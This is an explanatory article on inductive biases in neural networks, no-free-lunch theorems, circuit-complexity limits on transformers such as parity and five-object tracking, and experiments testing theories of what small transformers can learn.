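# Inductive biases that limit what neural networks learn, and whether models can detect those limits

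## Inductive bias, and what it means for a model to detect a limit

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the training data that influences which solution a learner reaches. The learner is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer. Training normally starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

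Training examples cover only some of the inputs a network will later receive, and its behaviour on the rest depends on its inductive bias. A bias that helps a network learn one pattern from a few examples may prevent it from learning another. This matters to people who rely on a network and would like to know, ideally from the network itself, where it will fail. It also matters to linguists and psychologists, who have argued for decades about how much children bring to language learning.

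### Why data alone predict nothing

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the need for a bias with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from whether it is hot, bright in colour and smelly. Writing each answer as one bit gives 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A rule labels each bowl as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the person has tried six of the bowls and liked none of them. Only four of the 256 rules fit this experience, and they differ only on the two untried bowls, which have the codes 110 and 111.

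| Untried bowl | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| 111 | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

For each untried bowl, two of the four rules give one answer and two give the other. Any guess about the pair is right on both bowls under one rule, right on one bowl under two rules, and wrong on both under the remaining rule. The average error across the four rules is one half, the same as for a coin toss.

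The same thing happens at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner knows the correct output for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For each remaining input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. More data reduce the number of functions that fit, but those functions always split evenly among the possible outputs for each remaining input.

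Most people would still bet that the last two bowls are as bad as the first six. The bet may well be sensible, but it relies on a preference for uniform rules that doesn't come from the six bowls. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. The function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, so nearly everyone expects it to send 0 to 0. But the formula x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the three observations equally well and sends 0 to 9. A preference for low-degree polynomials would rule this formula out, but that preference does very badly on other functions that look simple, such as rounding down to the nearest multiple of ten.

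Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, the first makes fewer errors on unseen inputs for as many target functions as the second does. This holds even if one algorithm picks the method that did best on a set of held-back examples and the other picks the method that did worst.

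Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the count gives every possible function equal weight. They argue that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gave no adequate reason for assuming it. They accept the weaker claim that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This claim is enough to show that a learner must have an inductive bias, which determines where it fails as well as where it succeeds.

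Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but deny that it describes the problems people want to solve. They measure the simplicity of a string of bits by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Few strings are simple, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, but real datasets compress well. Networks are also biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones.

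A more direct test is to change the strength of the preference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with yes/no functions of seven bits. These functions have 128 possible inputs, and training on 64 of them leaves about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit. A learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks that started from small random weights had a strong preference for simple functions and did well when the target was simple. Starting from weights with eight times the spread weakened the preference, and errors on simple targets rose markedly. Both versions did poorly on very complex targets. These are small networks on artificial problems, but the bias helped to the extent that it matched the target, as the theorem would suggest.

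Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from experience which kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it. They imagine a population of creatures, each with a fixed function that maps each of the 19 numbers to one of the 19. A creature survives the day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection therefore needs a starting population that already favours some functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry provides one, because molecules can form simple computing circuits, which makes the functions those circuits compute more common. They also warn that "simple" has no absolute meaning, since any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen description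 language.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Researchers trace the bias of a neural network mainly to its architecture, its initial weights, its optimiser and the encoding of its input.

The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. To isolate its effect, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift*, gave untrained networks random weights and measured how complicated the resulting functions were. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. These networks almost always computed simple, smoothly varying functions, however many layers they had and however large the weights were. With some other units, the functions became more complicated as the number of layers and the size of the weights increased. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from certain popular components and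 is not a property of all neural networks. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slow variation over fast. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested initial weights and input encoding on the same tasks. In one task, a network had to learn a concept defined over 16 objects from five labelled examples, with the objects given either as four-bit strings or as small pictures. With random initial weights and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.4% depending on the architecture and the encoding. The simplest architecture reached 67.1% on bits and 63.5% on pictures. Bencomo and colleagues then used meta-learning, which searches for initial weights and step sizes that make a whole family of tasks easy to learn.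 Every combination of architecture and encoding then scored between 82.3% and 85.8%. Good initial weights can apparently replace much of what an architecture contributes, at least on tasks like those used in the search, but all the architectures failed on tasks far from these.

The optimiser is the exact rule for changing the weights, and gradient descent comes in many variants. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of variant affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, introducing two digits at a time. Performance on the earlier digits fell much more sharply with the optimiser Adam than with Shampoo, and smaller steps did not fix this. The effect can be harder to notice in financial forecasting, where *Same Error,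 Different Function* (2026) reports that the optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when the errors on test data are statistically indistinguishable.

### How a transformer processes text

Essentially all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes its standard design. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words rather than single letters. The input layer then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector, the positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The model needs this encoding because the operations that follow have no built-in way to account for order.

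The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between positions. For a position i the layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every position j a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score and turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

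Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Position i receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its share αᵢⱼ, so positions whose keys match its query well contribute more. A small network then processes each position separately. In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model uses the last position's final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

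A single pass runs the input through the model's layers once. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same, and so does the number of sequential steps. A model can take more steps by writing a chain of thought, in which it adds each intermediate token to its input and runs another pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers that can do this are strictly more powerful than those that cannot. A claim that transformers are unable to do something therefore has to specify whether they may write intermediate steps.

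### Three ways of being unable to learn

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) begin *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* with an engineer training a network whose accuracy goes up and down without ever becoming acceptable. They point out that quite different faults could cause this. Their example is parity, the function that outputs 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

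A model may have no setting of its weights that computes the function, which is a limit of expressivity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, so neither more data nor longer training would make it succeed. Chiang and Cholak had shown in 2022 that two layers can be enough, but their design needs a positional encoding that depends on the length of the input as well as on position. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer design that does not need a length-dependent encoding.

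Suitable weights may also exist without training ever finding them, which is a limit of learnability. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity and found that they failed to fit even their training examples. They take this as evidence of an obstacle in optimisation. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. When inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function that has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, since every flip changes the answer, and the paper proves that transformers cannot learn it at those lengths.

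The problem may instead be that the data do not single out the right rule. Suppose the labels of the six bowls of oatmeal had agreed with parity. Parity and three other rules would still fit, and a network that got all six labels right could have learned any of them. Its answers for the last two bowls may therefore be wrong, even though the right weights exist and training has reached zero error. More examples would help, as would a bias towards the right rule.

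The long dispute over how children learn language concerns this kind of data shortage. Nativists hold that learners need innate structure specific to a domain, such as language, while empiricists hold that general-purpose learning from experience is enough. Nativists appeal to the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children's input is too sparse to determine the grammar they acquire. The two camps differ less than their names suggest. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* observes that nobody denies the brain has some innate structure, and Marcus (2018), a nativist, writes in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that much of what is innate consists of mechanisms for learning.

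*Language acquisition* (2023) connects this debate to machine learning by treating Universal Grammar, the innate endowment for language that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed, as a possible inductive bias of a language model. The open question is how specific to language the bias must be. The no-free-lunch argument does not settle this, because it shows only that some bias is necessary. The success of similar networks in many domains does not settle it either, because, as *The New Associationism* (2026) points out, a learning mechanism can be common to several domains and still carry biases specific to one of them.

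### Three ways of detecting a limit

"Detecting a limit" is also ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it can mean that a model marks a single answer as doubtful, such as the product of two long numbers. One such mark is the answer probability, which is the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

Self-prediction is a separate ability: forecasting, before any attempt, which kinds of task will go wrong. For example, a model might predict that its multiplication will become unreliable beyond a certain number of digits. A model might be good at flagging doubtful products after computing them, yet be unable to predict at what length its answers become unreliable.

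To observe its own processing, a model needs privileged access, meaning information about its own states that nobody could recover from the input alone. A correct self-prediction does not show that a model has this access. A language model might predict that it will miscount the letters in a word because its training text included many complaints about language models doing so, and anyone who had read those complaints could make the same prediction.

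Inductive bias makes all of this harder, because a learner's confidence comes from the same preferences as its answers. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who begins by treating every possible function as equally likely. However much data she collects, she still gives every possible output for a new input the same probability. In the oatmeal example, she would give each untried bowl a one-half chance of being tasty. Her doubt is fully justified, but it leaves her unable to predict anything. A learner that prefers simple rules would be fairly sure that both bowls are bad. If both are in fact tasty, it is confidently wrong about each, and the six labels it has don't reveal the mistake. To find out, it would need to try more bowls, or to know something about its own preferences and the kinds of rule on which they mislead it.

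## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Mathematicians can prove limits on expressivity without training a model. Parity has become the standard test case because no function of n bits depends more heavily on each bit.

### Sensitivity to single bits

Kozachinskiy and colleagues measure this dependence by average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs of the same length.

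Three bits have eight possible inputs. The table compares parity with majority, the function that outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are ones.

| Ones in the input | Number of such inputs | Flips that change parity | Flips that change majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Flipping any bit changes parity, so parity's average sensitivity on three bits is 3. For majority, six of the eight inputs have a sensitivity of 2 and the other two have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The gap widens as inputs get longer. For 101 bits, the average is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority, because a single flip can change the majority only when the input has exactly 50 or 51 ones.

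### Parity with hard and soft attention

The first results on parity were negative. In 2020 Hahn proved that a simplified transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity if it uses hard attention, in which each position takes its information from the single position with the highest score. The proof sets some of the input bits to values that attract the attention, so that the output no longer depends on all of the remaining bits, whereas parity still does. Hao and colleagues strengthened the result in 2022 by showing that these transformers compute only functions that can be computed by a class of simple circuits, which cannot compute parity.

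The proofs might explain why trained transformers do poorly on parity. But ordinary transformers use soft attention, which mixes information from many positions, and a transformer with soft attention can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer design of 2022 does this by counting the ones and then checking whether the count is even. Take the input 101. In outline, the first layer attends equally to every position, which gives the fraction of ones, 2/3. The positional encoding contains each position's number divided by the input length, so the three positions have the values 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3. Only position 2 matches the fraction of ones. The second layer tests whether the match is at an even or an odd position, and 2 is even, so the parity is 0.

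The match depends on dividing by the input's length, and in a model that writes text most positions have no information about that length. Two designs from 2025 avoided this problem, but both had drawbacks. Kozachinskiy and Steifer used three layers, but every position had to draw on all the others, and they did not bound how fast the numbers in the positional encoding grow. Yang and colleagues needed only two layers and a start marker, but their design relied on hard attention and on a version of layer normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors) without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. Standard gradient methods cannot train a network with these two features.

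### Why one layer is not enough

All of these designs had at least two layers, and nobody knew whether one layer was enough. Older methods for proving limits on one-layer transformers divide the input bits between two people and show that they must exchange a lot of information to compute the function. These methods fail for parity, because one person only has to tell the other whether their share contains an odd number of ones.

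The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues starts from the attention formula. With a single layer, only attention at the last position affects the output. Suppose that the last bit is fixed, which also fixes the query. The contribution of any earlier position i then depends on its bit xᵢ in the simplest possible way: it has one value, a, if the bit is 0 and another, b, if the bit is 1. This is the same as the linear expression a + (b − a)xᵢ. Attention adds up such contributions and divides by the sum of the weights, so every number it outputs is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits:

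(a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / (b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁)

The rest of the layer applies a fixed number of simple operations to these ratios. Kozachinskiy and colleagues write the whole calculation as a logical formula about real numbers and simplify it with the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem. This leaves a list of polynomials in the input bits whose signs determine the output. Longer inputs add variables, but the number of polynomials and their maximum degree stay the same.

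Flipping a bit can change the output only if it changes the sign of at least one polynomial. Kane proved in 2014 that, for a polynomial of bounded degree, the average number of bits whose flipping changes its sign is at most about √n, multiplied by some power of log n. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer therefore grows no faster than that, while the average sensitivity of parity is n, so a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity on long enough inputs. The proof allows the transformer to calculate with exact real numbers, so higher precision would not remove this limit.

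The bound is nearly the best possible, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows as √n. The layer averages the bits and compares the result with a threshold from the positional encoding.

The same paper's four-layer design for parity uses soft attention, needs no layer normalisation, and works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. It concentrates attention on the position whose number equals the count of ones. If the input has at least one 1 but not too many, three layers are enough. The first computes a number that varies with the count, and the second amplifies it using sums of powers of the position numbers. The third scores the correct position above all others by a margin that grows as n⁶. Even positions hold the value +1 and odd ones −1, so the sign of the result gives the parity. For inputs with many ones, an extra layer first splits the bits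 into a fixed number of interleaved strings, which the later layers process in parallel.

This design's positional encoding includes the tenth power of the position number, which reaches 10²⁰ at position 100. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider such polynomial growth practical, but whether training would find these weights is a separate question.

### The ceiling on a single pass

Researchers describe everything a transformer can compute in a single pass by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The following classes all allow size to grow as a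 polynomial in the input length n.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Checking whether all items in a list differ |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Parity, sorting, multiplication |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows as log n | Tracking the order of five objects |

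Each class contains the ones above it. Majority gates make parity easy because they can test, for every k at once, whether an input contains at least k ones. For three bits, parity is 1 if the input contains at least one 1 but not at least two, or if it contains three. Without majority gates, circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot compute parity. *Applicative theories can count* (2026) cites this as one of the very few results that separate one circuit class from another.

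Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how to convert a transformer into a circuit by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joining these circuits layer by layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit's depth is also fixed. If attention always selects a single position, AND, OR and NOT gates are enough, and the transformer is in AC⁰. Soft attention averages n numbers, which requires majority gates. A transformer with soft attention is therefore in TC⁰, provided that it stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, roughly the number of bits needed to write down a position.

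This upper bound is essentially exact. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers with this precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input.

### Tracking five objects

Sorting and multiplication are within TC⁰, so the ceiling is not especially low. The best-known problem thought to lie above it involves following a sequence of changes. Imagine five books on a shelf, in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the books in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 5, then those in places 1 and 3:

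ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → CEBDA

The same three swaps in reverse order would give ECADB, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. Five books have 120 possible orders, and mathematicians call the group of all their rearrangements S₅. The word problem for S₅ asks whether a given sequence of rearrangements puts every book back where it started. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of state tracking with practical tasks such as following the characters in a story, analysing chess moves and working out what a program does.

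The problem can be solved quickly in parallel by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, using a 120 × 120 table to look up each result. Each round halves the length of the sequence, so 1,000 moves take ten rounds and 2,000 take eleven. The number of rounds grows as log n, so the problem is in NC¹. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers used this method, it would run out of layers once the sequence was long enough.

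A cleverer method might solve the five-object problem at fixed depth, but that would mean TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ translates into a word problem for S₅, so a family of fixed-depth circuits with majority gates that solved the five-object problem would solve everything in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer with log n bits of precision can solve the problem at every length in a single pass. The argument needs at least five objects because the rearrangements of four form a solvable group, which can be built up in stages from groups in which order doesn't matter. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve the word problem for any solvable group.

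The theorem rules out a single fixed model that works at every length, but it does not prove that a particular model must fail on the texts it can receive. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers can do this kind of tracking if their number of layers grows as log n. A text of 256,000 tokens would need only about 18 rounds of pairing, and many large models have more layers than that.

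### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ really differ

The two classes are widely conjectured to differ, but no proof appears to have been published by early December 2026. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, from November 2026, still treats a separation as hypothetical and notes that any separation would show up in a regular language that is complete for NC¹. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, and the S₅ problem, with its 120 orders, is an example.

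AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory that autumn, but none of these results seems to settle this one. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, as described in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. This result concerns computing polynomials with arithmetic operations, not the depth of logic circuits.

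A result published the next day is closer in subject. OpenAI's paper on multiplying matrices also contains a lower bound for general Boolean circuits, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Checking whether all the items in a list differ takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to n. But the new bound is on circuit size, and the list problem needs very little depth because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once, so the bound cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

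A seemingly small improvement on known lower bounds could separate TC⁰ from NC¹. Circuits of majority-type gates with depth d are known to need roughly n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) connections to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of this form for an NC¹-complete problem, holding for every c above 1, would prove that the two classes differ.

Even widely believed conjectures warrant some caution. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, after hundreds of papers had used it to derive limits on algorithms. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, single-pass transformers would still be confined to TC⁰, but that limit would no longer rule out the five-object problem.

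### What a chain of thought adds

The five-object problem becomes easy when the model writes out intermediate steps, recording the new order of the books after each swap. The next pass only has to combine the latest order with the next swap, and 120 orders and ten possible swaps give just 1,200 cases. The number of layers therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of swaps. Huang and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to solve tracking problems of this kind step by step.

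The computational power that a chain of thought adds depends on its maximum length. The table gives results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected for transformers with about log n bits of precision. Some results assume averaging hard attention, which divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

| Intermediate tokens allowed | Attention | What the transformer can compute |
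|---|---|---|
| About log n | Soft | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Averaging hard | Every linear-time function, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Averaging hard | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Soft | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that moves along the tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A transformer can't store the tape, but it can write out a record of every step. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the previous movements to get the head's position. It then uses attention to find the last step when the head was there, and reads off the symbol that the machine wrote.

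The extra power in these results may require many steps. A chain of about log n tokens leaves the transformer inside TC⁰, so a model that writes only a few words before answering a very long question gets none of that power.

### Recurrent and state-space networks

A recurrent network processes its input one token at a time, updating a fixed-size vector called the state. Because it performs one sequential step per token, neither parity nor the five-object problem is difficult in principle. The state has to distinguish two possibilities for parity and 120 for the five-object problem. But training is slow, because each step can't start until the previous one finishes.

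State-space models such as Mamba remove most of this delay by making the update linear. The new state is the old one multiplied by a matrix, plus a vector, where the matrix and vector both depend on the current token. Two linear updates can be combined into one, just as two rearrangements can, so a computer can process many of them at once. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that common designs of this type also remain within TC⁰. Although they look like recurrent networks, they have the same difficulty with five objects as transformers do.

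What a model can compute depends largely on which matrices its design allows. A model whose state is a single number starting at 1 can compute parity if each 1 in the input multiplies the state by −1 and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The state's final sign then gives the parity. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so the sign can never change. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues showed in 2025 that allowing negative values makes parity possible.

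The same change has a larger effect on DeltaNet, another linear design. DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is normally between 0 and 1. If β is 2 and k is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the matrix swaps the first two entries of a five-entry list and leaves the rest in place. Other choices of k produce the other swaps, so a single layer can track the order of the books through any number of swaps without writing anything down. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with log n bits of precision can match this.

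Some newer models combine DeltaNet layers with attention layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a minimum chain-of-thought length for transformers with standard attention and shows that a hybrid can work with a shorter one. The comparison is not exact, because the hybrid in the proof uses a restricted form of attention.

### Assumptions that can reverse a theorem

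A theorem about transformers applies to one mathematical version of them, and a small change to that version can make a provably impossible task possible. Changing from hard to soft attention did this for parity. Changing the width, the number of units in a layer, can do it too. The one-layer proof assumes that the width stays the same as inputs get longer. Without that assumption, a single layer could average the n bits and pass the result to a small network with about n ReLU units. That network can compute a zigzag function that is high when the number of ones is odd and low when it is even. For three bits, the function would take the values 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the averages 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This construction uses a different network for each input length, so it does not contradict the theorem.

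Numerical precision also limits what a transformer can compute. Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this reduces a transformer with soft attention from TC⁰ to AC⁰. An equal share of attention among n positions is 1/n, which a fixed number of bits cannot represent once n is large enough. Since parity is not in AC⁰, no transformer with fixed precision can compute it at every length, however many layers it has. The four-layer design for parity avoids this limit only because its numbers may become more precise as the input grows.

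Lower precision can add abilities as well as remove them. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models with one stack of layers for the input and another for the output, without positional encodings. With unlimited precision, such a model can tell whether a text contains more a's than b's, but not whether it contains exactly five a's. With floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use, the reverse is true.

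The first half holds because attention takes averages. A text of five a's and a text of ten a's have the same average, so without positional encodings the model cannot distinguish them. Rounding removes this obstacle but limits how high the model can count. In a small number format that Ahvonen and colleagues use as an example, 9 is not available and rounds to 8, so repeatedly adding 1 never gets past 8. Every floating-point format has such a limit. Sums give exact counts below the limit, including five, but the same result for all larger counts. The model therefore can't compare two large counts or determine whether a large count is odd or even.

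In this setting, a chain of thought doesn't expand what the model can recognise. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that, however much it writes, the model can only recognise properties that depend on how many times each token occurs, up to a fixed limit. If its output never ends, it eventually repeats forever a sequence in which no token appears twice.

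## Small networks trained on tasks with known solutions

Expressivity proofs show whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Researchers can test this by training small networks on tasks such as parity, for which they can calculate the right answer for every input. Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories of the transformer predict about 19 such tasks, then compared the predictions with experiments.

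### Seven theories and three tests

Six of the theories replace the transformer with a simplified version that is easier to analyse, and predict that a task is easy if this version can do it at every input length. The seventh, Sensitivity, is about training.

| Theory | Simplified version of the transformer | Examples of tasks predicted to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention, to earlier positions only | Majority, parity, looking up an item in a list |
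| AC⁰ | Hard attention in both directions | Majority, parity |
| TC⁰ | Soft attention | Finding a path through a graph |
| C-RASP | Programs that can only count earlier positions meeting some condition | Parity, looking up an item in a list |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Many small computers that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | Finding a path through a graph |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | A fixed amount of information passing from any first part of the text to the rest | Majority, binary addition |
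| Sensitivity | None; a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length | Parity |

The theories often make conflicting predictions. BAPO predicts that parity is easy, because a single bit records whether the first part of the text contains an odd number of ones. It predicts that majority is hard, because the number of ones in the first part takes more bits to write down as the text gets longer. The sensitivity theory predicts that parity is hard and majority is easy.

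The 19 tasks come from seven families:

- functions of all the bits in a string, such as majority and parity;
- returning the symbol at a stated position, or combining the bits at two or three stated positions;
- combining the bits at two or three hidden positions, which the network has to discover from examples;
- adding two binary numbers;
- predicting which brackets may legally come next in a nested string, with one or two types of bracket and with limited or unlimited depth;
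- repeated look-up, known as k-hop induction;
- checking whether a list of links contains a given link, or whether a path joins two points.

In k-hop induction, the network finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and moves to the symbol just after it. In the sequence c b a c d a, the last symbol is a, and the earlier a is followed by c, so the one-hop answer is c. A second hop goes from that c back to the c at the beginning, which is followed by b, so the two-hop answer is b.

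Altabaa and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of a single length, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same length. They varied the number of training examples from 256 to 65,536 and repeated each run five times. In the second, they trained on lengths 8 to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256, trying three model sizes with nine positional encodings. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with their reasoning turned off.

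They rescaled most accuracies so that the best constant answer scores zero, and required 90% on this scale. For a yes/no question with balanced answers, that means 95% accuracy. A task counted as easy if at least one run or model reached the threshold at the largest size or, in the second test, at every size. Under this generous rule, parity over hidden positions counted as easy in the first test, although at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length from 64 upwards.

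### "Hard" predictions held up better

The table shows how often each theory was right. The first two columns of results split the first test by type of prediction.

| Theory | "Hard" predictions correct | "Easy" predictions correct | Correct on longer inputs | Correct for pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
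| TC⁰ | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| All theories | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 | 60 of 102 | 49 of 109 |

In the first test, 85% of the "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 57% of the "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to how the "easy" predictions were made. Some are based on weights that a researcher designed by hand, which training may never find. Others are based only on a theory not ruling the task out.

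Some of the agreement reflects how many tasks turned out to be hard. Predicting "hard" for every task would have been right on 11 of the 19 tasks in the first test, one more than TC⁰ or MPC. It would also have been right on 15 of 17 tasks for pretrained models, a higher accuracy than any theory's. C-RASP's scores of 16 out of 19 in the first test and 13 out of 16 in the second are more impressive.

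Transformers also learned some tasks that were predicted to be hard. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all assume hard attention, so they predict that transformers cannot solve majority. Small transformers learned it and still solved it at eight times the longest training length. C-RASP predicts that even one-hop induction is hard, because its programs cannot search for a symbol that matches another. Transformers also learned this task, and 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding generalized to length 256.

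Altabaa and colleagues also proved how much this kind of search matters in a task where a query names one of 2ᵐ labelled items in a list and the model must find it. A single attention head can do this using vectors of length m + 2, while a C-RASP program needs a size of at least a constant times 2ᵐ/m. For m = 20, m + 2 is 22 and 2ᵐ/m is about 52,000.

Combining steps was much harder than performing a single step. Networks solved two-hop induction only for sequences of eight symbols, and never solved three-hop induction. They could look up one symbol at every length but could not learn the parity of two or three bits at stated positions. They learned binary addition only for short numbers, although accuracy on longer ones improved with more data.

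### Why parity fails in training

Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP and Sensitivity all correctly predicted that parity would be hard. The first three did so because their simplified transformers cannot compute parity at all. However, the designs with soft attention show that real transformers can compute it.

The results at length eight suggest that the obstacle lies in training. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and in the runs with the largest training set the network trained on each one about 2,000 times, always with the right answer. It could have succeeded by memorizing the 256 answers, without generalizing. Yet its accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, where guessing gives about 50%.

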